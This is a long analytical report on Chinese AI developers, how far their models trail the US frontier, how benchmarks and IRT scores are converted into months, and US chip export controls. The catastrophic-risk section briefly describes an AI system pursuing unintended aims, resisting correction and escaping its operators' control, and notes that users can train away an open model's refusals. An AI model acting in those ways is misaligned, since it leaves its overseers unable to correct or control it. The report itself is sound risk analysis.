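# Prospects and consequences of a Chinese developer reaching the AI frontier

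## The Chinese developers and what reaching the frontier would mean

Several Chinese companies build large language models, AI systems that answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks on a computer. Their best models now rank close behind the strongest American ones. The frontier is the highest general capability that any AI model has shown at a given date. American companies, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic, have held it since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Chinese companies have followed with less computing power and under US export controls on advanced chips. If one of them caught up, the commercial and military consequences would be large. The safety consequences might be large too, because whoever builds the most capable model is also the first to deal with any new danger it brings.

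### The developers

DeepSeek, of Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and took no outside money until June 2026. It then raised more than 50 billion yuan, and about 100 billion more in October, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. The new shareholders include the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the battery maker CATL, the internet company Tencent and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026). The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026) reports that a stock market listing is to follow. DeepSeek's current model is V4.1-Flash, last updated on 17 October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026). It is the smallest model in its family, but DeepSeek (2026) withdrew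 the older and larger V4-Pro in September because Flash outperformed it. The company has promised a V4.1-Pro without giving a date.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, funds its Qwen models from its own business and designs some of its own AI chips. It launched its latest flagship model, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model, claims it beats GPT-6.1-Sol* reports that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training.

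Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up that relies on private investment. It recently raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and may list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, its flagship model since late October, has about 3 trillion parameters.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which reuses an older model with 750 billion parameters and passes data through 28 of its layers twice. Z.ai claims that this makes the model perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but it published no full benchmark results. The Russian report *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026) rightly treats the comparison as the developer's own claim.

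Two larger companies fund their AI work with revenue from other products. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, develops the models behind the Doubao chatbot. Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, develops the MiMo family of models.

### How a developer makes and releases a model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the parameters until the model predicts each next piece of text well. This gives the model its general knowledge and ability, and requires a long, unbroken run using a great deal of computing power. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, more selective set of worked examples and of tasks on which the training process rewards successful attempts. This turns a text predictor into an assistant or a programmer. Developers also usually teach the model to refuse dangerous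 requests during post-training.

A company can therefore release a better model without pretraining a new one. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports, citing the company's statement, that Kimi K3.1 Pro is an upgrade of Kimi K3 to which Moonshot devoted much more computing power in post-training. GLM-5.4 also builds on a model that Z.ai had already pretrained. Outside pressure can affect either stage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a more capable one) affect post-training and so slow the intermediate releases first. He said limits on rented computing power would hinder the big pretraining runs that new flagships need. A company short of computing power may thus keep releasing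 improved versions for some time while its next generation is delayed.

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation it takes to run. The largest Chinese models divide their parameters among many sub-networks, or "experts", and use only a few at a time. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for any one request, according to The Indian Express. Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). The whole model must still fit in memory, but each token takes only as much computation as it would in a much smaller model.

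A developer decides whether to publish a model's parameters, or weights. If it does, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them by further training. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash this way under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). A developer cannot recall an open-weight model or see what people do with it, and a user with modest skill can train away its refusals. With a closed model, every request passes through the developer's service, where the developer can watch for abuse and cut off customers.

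Chinese companies built much of their reputation on open weights, but not all of their top models are open now. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the closed Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships. But Alibaba had sold its largest "Max" models only as a service until August 2026, when it promised to open the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Three months later it kept the successor closed. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* presents the change as a commercial move to tie customers to an Alibaba subscription. Smaller Qwen4 models are still due to come out with open weights. Moonshot promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for 4 November, and Z.ai said it would publish those of GLM-5.4 after a further safety check.

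### Main dates, January 2025 to December 2026

In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) writes that the American lead fell from years to months with DeepSeek R1, and seemingly to weeks with the models of July 2026. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, Chow's newspaper. The dates of the later Kimi releases and of the delays below come from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times.

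- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1.
- July 2025: Moonshot releases Kimi K2.
- 6 November 2025: Moonshot releases Kimi K2 Thinking.
- January 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K2.5.
- June 2026: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 draws wide attention in the United States.
- July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3.
- 19 November 2026: a US rule takes effect that requires licences for large amounts of advanced computing power rented to Chinese companies in overseas data centres.
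- End of November 2026: Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due that month, has not appeared. The new US rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to one person familiar with the matter.
- Around the middle of 2027: the date to which Moonshot's Kimi K4 could slip, on an insider's estimate.

### Follower, parity and lead

A developer that trails the frontier by some months is a follower. It reaches parity when its best model matches the frontier within measurement error, and it has the lead when its best model is ahead of everyone else's.

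Alibaba's coding results for Qwen4-Max show why the allowance for measurement error matters. The company reported a score of 75.7, against 75.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and 74.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A half-point difference on a developer's own test, which nobody outside the company has repeated, is not evidence of a lead. The scores are also only weak evidence of parity, because the frontier concerns general capability and coding is one part of it.

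Reaching the frontier also means matching the single best model anywhere. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into one number. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that this put it above GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By that measure Moonshot had overtaken the flagships of two of the three leading American developers but had still not reached the frontier. A Chinese company can lead a narrower field, such as open-weight models, for years without reaching it. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it found that the model was the most capable Chinese model to date and an advance on the best open-weight models, but remained behind the leading American systems.

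"Catching up" usually means matching a released model. This is the easiest kind of match to check because outsiders can run the same tests on both models, though people disagree about how informative those tests are. After Kimi K3 came out, sceptics objected that impressive demonstrations such as games and dashboards are weak evidence of how well a model handles harder, less visible work, such as finding faults in a large existing codebase.

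Matching American developers' unreleased models is a more demanding standard. In June 2026, when GLM-5.2 won praise for matching Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at multi-step tasks, the US administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. A Chinese developer could have equalled every model on public sale at the time and still have been a generation behind. Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well also have very good models that they have not shown, but he gave no evidence for this. Start-ups that need investors and customers seem to have little reason to hide their best work, but a state-backed project might, and outsiders would have trouble telling.

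The number of copies a developer can run also matters. If two companies have equally capable models but one has ten times the chips, it can run ten times as many copies. DeepSeek has already reached this limit. Weekly use of V4.1-Flash through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, quadrupled within two months to 59.2 trillion tokens by mid-November. On 16 November DeepSeek began capping conversation length and daily use for free users, and it shifted the computing power to paying customers. OhmyNews attributes the caps to a shortage of chips and data centres.

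Domestic chips only partly ease the shortage. DeepSeek now serves much of its traffic on Huawei's Ascend processors, according to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*. UDN's *陸算力助攻AI獲利爆發 德銀估推理API毛利率高達80%* reports that one Ascend 950DT has about 42 per cent of the output of an Nvidia Blackwell-generation card, based on figures the company published on 1 December from about two hours of live operation. At that rate, DeepSeek needs about 2.4 Ascend cards to do the work of one Blackwell card. Better software can make up some of the difference. Alibaba says Qwen4-Max uses nearly half as many tokens as its predecessor on certain tasks, which lets the same chips do almost twice the work.

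The number of copies a developer can run matters a great deal for AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems, because the developer's progress would depend on how many copies it can keep running as researchers. It matters much less for the spread of an open-weight model. Once the weights are public, anyone in any country with suitable hardware can run copies, even if the developer itself is short of chips.

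### Catastrophic risk and the question in two parts

Global catastrophic risk is the chance of worldwide harm that kills many millions of people or does damage from which societies would not recover for generations. The risk from advanced AI takes three main forms.

The most familiar risk is that a person or group could misuse a model to cause mass harm, either by making a biological or chemical weapon or by attacking the computer systems that run power grids and hospitals. Governments already take the risk of cyberattacks seriously. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that models able to accelerate cyber threats dramatically were only months away.

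Loss of control can occur without a malicious user. An AI system might pursue aims its developer did not intend, resist correction, and have the ability and access to resist successfully. The danger grows with capability and exists inside the developer's laboratory as well as after release.

AI could make a war between states more destructive or quicker to escalate. The contest over AI could also help start a war, for example if a government came to believe that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. American officials quoted by Axios fear that China could use powerful models in cyber operations and military decision-making. Officials in Beijing have good reason to fear the same of the United States.

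A Chinese developer at the frontier could affect all of these. The size of the effect depends on how likely the developer is to remain a follower, reach parity or take the lead, and on what difference its safety practice makes in each position. That practice includes how it tests for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it builds, how well it guards its weights and whether it publishes them. The measure throughout is marginal risk, the risk that a developer or model adds to what would exist without it. When a follower releases a model, something of similar ability has usually been available elsewhere for months, though often behind safeguards that an open-weight copy lacks. A leader has no earlier model of similar ability to learn from. If its model is the first that can help a novice build a weapon, or the first that can escape its operators' control, the developer has to discover this through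 its own tests.

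## How far behind Chinese models are, and how the gap is measured

In 2026, most testers who expressed the gap in general capability as a length of time found the best Chinese models about four to eight months behind the best American ones. Other figures from that year range from a few weeks to eleven months, and some are percentages that aren't converted into time. The figures differ largely because testers use different tests and different rules for converting scores into time.

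### From test scores to ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. There is no obvious way to combine raw scores from different benchmarks, since a point on a hard benchmark takes more ability than a point on an easy one. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from human exams, addresses this by using the record of which students solved which questions to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. In AI testing, models take the place of students.

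CAISI (2026) used the simplest version of IRT in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it published on 1 May. Each model gets one number for ability and each task gets one number for difficulty. The formula is

success probability = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. The consequences are easier to see in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this formula the odds are e^(ability − difficulty). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities.

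On CAISI's ability scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's are 0.08, a success rate of about 7 per cent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten, which raises the ratio to 14 but leaves the success rate at about 7 per cent.

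The same gap produces a much smaller difference in success rates on easy tasks. On tasks where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, the formula predicts that DeepSeek V4 Pro will succeed about 89% of the time. A test made up mostly of such tasks would make the two models seem nearly equal.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the index gives each benchmark two numbers, the ability a model needs to score 50 per cent and a slope. The slope measures how sharply scores rise with ability, and so how well the benchmark separates models of similar strength. CAISI's version has no slope. A model can receive an ECI score without having taken every benchmark, which is useful because few models have.

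### From ability to months

Testers convert an ability score into a backward-looking gap by finding how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current score. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier, so it put the gap at eight months. The frontier had gained about 460 points in that time, or nearly 60 a month. If it had gained points half as fast, the same 460-point difference would have been a gap of sixteen months. So if the leaders speed up, the gap in months can shrink even while the difference in ability grows.

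Frontier scores also rise in jumps, so a follower rarely matches an earlier frontier score exactly, and the measured lag depends on which date the tester counts from. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI score of 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. That is above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Counting from the release of GPT-5, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, gives a lag of eight months. Epoch counts from the last day on which the frontier was no better than the follower. On a strict comparison of scores, that was the day before Gemini 3 Pro's release, which gives five months. Some of the difference between CAISI's results and Epoch's comes from this choice of starting date.

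Analysts can avoid this problem by fitting a trend line through each country's best models and measuring the horizontal distance between the lines. This method smooths out lucky and unlucky release dates, and it can show whether the gap is growing. But it hides a real break in the trend, because a single outstanding release barely moves the result.

The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. It is a forecast that depends on what the follower does next, whereas the backward-looking gap is measured from models that already exist. The two are equal only if both sides advance at the same steady speed.

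scaling01 worked out all of these for Kimi K3, days after Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026. Epoch had not yet scored the model, so scaling01 calculated an ECI of 155.5 from the benchmark results that Epoch and Moonshot had published by then. This put Kimi K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex, from February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, and much closer to the former. Interpolating between the two gave a backward-looking gap of 5.3 months. Trend lines gave 6.1 months.

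To measure the forward-looking gap, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April through a programme called Project Glasswing. It estimated the model's ECI at 161. The Chinese trend line reaches that level in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Counted from Kimi K3's announcement instead, the wait is less than eight months.

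The estimate for Kimi K3 had a 90 per cent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch's May 2026 scores, the top of that interval matched GPT-5.5, which was then less than three months old, and the bottom matched GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The difference between 5.3 and 6.1 months is small compared with that range.

The choice of index made a larger difference than the choice of counting rule. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was only 1.5 months behind when measured against the nearest models and 2.9 months behind when measured by trend lines. scaling01 prefers the ECI because agentic work and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 treats as a measure of everyday usefulness. The ECI seems the right choice for comparing general capability, but less clearly so for judging which model a company would buy.

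### What the measurements found

#### General capability

The longest series of estimates of the gap is Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models since 2023. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model available and measured the time since the best American model had last scored no higher, treating scores within one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was by then fourteen months old. The newest models in the comparison date from December 2025, so the average excludes the Chinese releases of 2026.

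Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. This is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between China and the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the American frontier models were closed. Epoch used a generous rule that counted an open model as caught up unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch instead required the open model to score strictly higher, the gap rose to six months. The open models trailed by an average of 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

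In July, CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, had similar overall capabilities to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. That implies a gap of about six months, down from the eight months CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring. The two results are weak evidence that the gap was closing, because they concern different developers and CAISI had slightly changed its set of tests by July.

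Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports two estimates from the autumn, cited here second-hand. Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models trailed the frontier by three to six months. If Epoch's estimate is comparable with its earlier ones, the gap in general capability did not narrow much over the year.

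#### Cyber capability

The tests most directly relevant to misuse measure cyber capability, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports on two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

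The second kind of test was an attack on a simulated network. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber capability even when it was new. UK AISI summed up the lag as 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network results less weight because they come from fewer tests.

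In CAISI's own cyber tests, GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6, a model from February. But a developer may not match April's models four months after their release. UK AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in cyber capability in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will make the same jumps.

In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in "The Last Ones", a multi-step cyberattack test. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven.

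The joint test also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models score higher for building more powerful attacks from each vulnerability. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target, on any of the 41. The most capable American models achieved it on an average of 20.

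The two institutes called these results preliminary and did not estimate the gap in months. Kimi K3's place on their trend chart is based only on ExploitBench and has a wide margin of error. CAISI's chart shows Chinese cyber capability still rising, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes. But Kimi K3 remained well short of the strongest American systems, even though it came out three months after Mythos Preview. Just after the best models improve sharply, a trailing model can be only a few months behind by the backward-looking measure and still lack the abilities that matter most for security.

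#### Percentages and index points

Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap between Chinese and US models as the percentage difference in their scores on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and practical tasks. The gap averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then fell to 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that it was 3 per cent by early October. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

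The gap of 3 per cent looks small because it compares the points each model scored. Measured by points missed, the gap is wider: DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 and Anthropic's missed 16.6, a difference of about 14 per cent. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. Neither this gap nor the 2.7 per cent gap that Stanford University has reported can be converted into months without knowing how fast scores on the relevant test have been rising.

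The gap on the Artificial Analysis index, by contrast, widened from three points to 18. In August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60, three points behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was also three points behind the leader. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

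Part of this apparent loss came from a change in measurement. Artificial Analysis had revised its method in the preceding weeks, and its additions included a test of how often a model invents facts, on which Chinese models did slightly worse. Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 before the revision, so its eight-point fall came from the new method. The rest of the gap reflects some mixture of the new tests and a stronger American model, and the published scores do not separate the two.

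| Source and subject | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | ECI, compared day by day | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, best open-weight models | January to May 2026 | ECI, with an allowance for error | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | IRT on tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | IRT, overall capability | Level with a model 6 months older |
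| scaling01, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Estimated ECI | 5.3 months by nearest models, 6.1 by trend lines, 11 looking forward |
| UK AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Exploit building and a simulated network | Step 17 of 32, against 28.5 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | October 2026 | LiveBench scores | 3 per cent |
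| Artificial Analysis index, in Tom's Hardware | Late November 2026 | Weighted average of benchmarks | 47 points, against 65 |

### Why the results disagree

Developers choose which benchmarks to publish and have an incentive to pick those that favor their models. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported and estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind.

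Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3 should be read with similar caution. It published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 counted 24 of the 35 that tested vision or agentic work, and none that tested cyber capability, biology, very long documents or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark that Epoch runs, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

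Kimi K3 did rank above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in independent tests of front-end coding (building what users see on a web page), according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the model had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. His claim fits the results in coding and on the Artificial Analysis index well, but not those in mathematics or cyber capability.

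Training to the test is harder to detect than selective reporting. If a developer trains a model on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, the model's score rises more than its general ability. Epoch considers this a plausible reason why open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks.

In CAISI's software engineering tests, Chinese models trailed American ones by more on a private benchmark than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of real programming faults, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74 per cent and Opus 4.6 solved 79 per cent. On PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and Opus 60 per cent. GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent on the public test and 42 per cent on the private one, against 81 and 78 per cent for GPT-5.5. Some of the difference between the benchmarks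 may come from the different kind of task PortBench sets.

Some observers who expected Chinese models to disappoint in use have changed their minds. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes earlier doubts that the models were as good as they looked, but concludes that GLM-5.2 lived up to its reputation. Training to the test may inflate the models' scores, but it may not account for most of their progress.

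Easy tests also hide differences. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100 per cent on three mathematics tests and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent. Even a much better model could hardly have scored higher. An index that includes many such tests in its average will show a smaller gap as all the models improve, even if the difference in ability stays the same. IRT corrects for this in principle, but only if the set also contains tasks hard enough to separate the strongest models.

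All of these measurements leave out unreleased models, so Epoch notes that its figures may understate the gap. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Chinese developers must also finish models before they release them, so only the difference between the American and Chinese delays would add to the gap. scaling01 suspects that American companies wait longer because they test more thoroughly for safety and face legal uncertainty about their most capable models. This could add about a month to the gap, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

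The number of tokens a model may use also affects the result. CAISI and UK AISI cap tokens at the same limit for every model. A model that needs more tokens to reach an answer will sometimes run out and score lower than it would with a higher limit. Without a cap, the score does not reflect the extra tokens an inefficient model uses. scaling01 makes this point about Kimi K3, which reasons less efficiently than its American rivals.

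Setting the limit in dollars would favour the Chinese models. A full run on UK AISI's network test cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. More attempts help only if the model can succeed at all, and DeepSeek V4 Pro stalled early on that test.

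### Objections to CAISI's findings

CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, which writes the export controls on advanced chips. A finding that Chinese models lag supports the claim that the controls work. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the Commerce Secretary used it to declare that "American AI dominates". In the same evaluation, CAISI also scored the models on how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives (NIST, 2025). A government can legitimately want to know this, but it shows that CAISI's interest in Chinese models is not purely technical.

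CAISI says it committed to the full set of benchmarks beforehand and did not select tests because DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on them. It also published the scores on which the model did well. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by 74 to 72 per cent on one of the science tests, and it was ahead on all three mathematics tests.

An open-weight model can also do badly because the tester has set it up wrongly. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. As a check, it reproduced the score that DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. This shows that the model was working properly on a question-and-answer test, but it is weaker evidence for long agentic tasks, where much depends on the software around the model. CAISI used the same basic software and token budgets for every model, which is fair but may suit some models better than others.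 Small choices in the setup can matter a good deal. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

CAISI defends the one-parameter formula as simple and good at predicting results. But the formula reduces all of a model's abilities to one number, and the gap in CAISI's own scores varies widely between tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 33 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on a private test of abstract reasoning and 5 percentage points behind on a test of expert science. CAISI weights five fields equally, and other weights would give a different gap in months. The published margin of error is 28 points for each model, which equals about two weeks of progress at the speed the frontier was moving. It accounts for chance in the results but not for the choice of fields or tests.

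Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench or rerun the private part of the abstract reasoning test, and these are two of the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 most. CAISI has good reason to keep them private, since developers could otherwise train models on them, but readers have to trust CAISI on the tests that most affect the result.

Using its own tests, UK AISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, although it works closely with CAISI and the two are not fully independent. Epoch, which has no part in export policy, put the gap at four to six months in early 2026, using a method that tends to produce smaller estimates than CAISI's. Disregarding CAISI's eight-month estimate would therefore still leave a gap of several months in general capability.

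## Computing power under export controls

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with a small share of the world's AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the computing power available in China, including what Chinese companies rent abroad, is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. This is about an eighth of the world's supply, and many competing companies have to share it. The United States uses export controls to keep China's supply small.

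### What developers use the chips for

Pretraining needs the most chips at once. As a rule of thumb, it takes six arithmetic operations per parameter in use for each token of text. Qwen4-Max has 71 billion parameters in use, so pretraining it on 30 trillion tokens (an assumed but plausible number) would take about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10^24 operations, about the same as DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Its estimate for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, is more than a hundred times as high, at 5 × 10^26, but it labels that figure speculative. More computation does not guarantee a better model. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index with about an eighth of the computation, according to an equally speculative estimate.

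The chips in a pretraining run must also work together. Each handles part of the model or part of the text, and they exchange results constantly for weeks. A thousand chips scattered over ten data centres are much less useful for pretraining than a thousand in one building.

Before the main training run, researchers train many smaller models to choose the design, the mix of text and the settings. They also need chips to test post-training methods. Estimates of the computation used to train a finished model leave out these experiments. A developer short of chips has to test fewer ideas, or test them on models so small that the results may not hold at full size. But experiments are easier to spread over several sites than the main run, because each is a separate job.

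Running copies of the finished model also takes chips, as DeepSeek's limits on free users in November showed. Weaker chips are better suited to this work than to pretraining, because a modest number of them can hold one copy and a fault interrupts only that copy's users.

### How the controls developed

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the present controls on 7 October 2022, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It restricted exports of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some chip-making equipment, and revised the rules a year later. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

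The policy has both tightened and loosened. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on sales to China itself. It had previously presumed that it would refuse applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips, but it now reviews them case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

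Renting chips remained the largest unsettled question. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to supply controlled chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is. But a Chinese developer could rent somebody else's chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS once advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology.

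### Where the chips come from

#### Legal imports and stockpiles

Nvidia legally delivered roughly one million AI chips to China in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Most were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had made weaker than its best products to stay under the export thresholds. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in the same year. Chinese developers can still train on the Nvidia chips imported before the rules changed.

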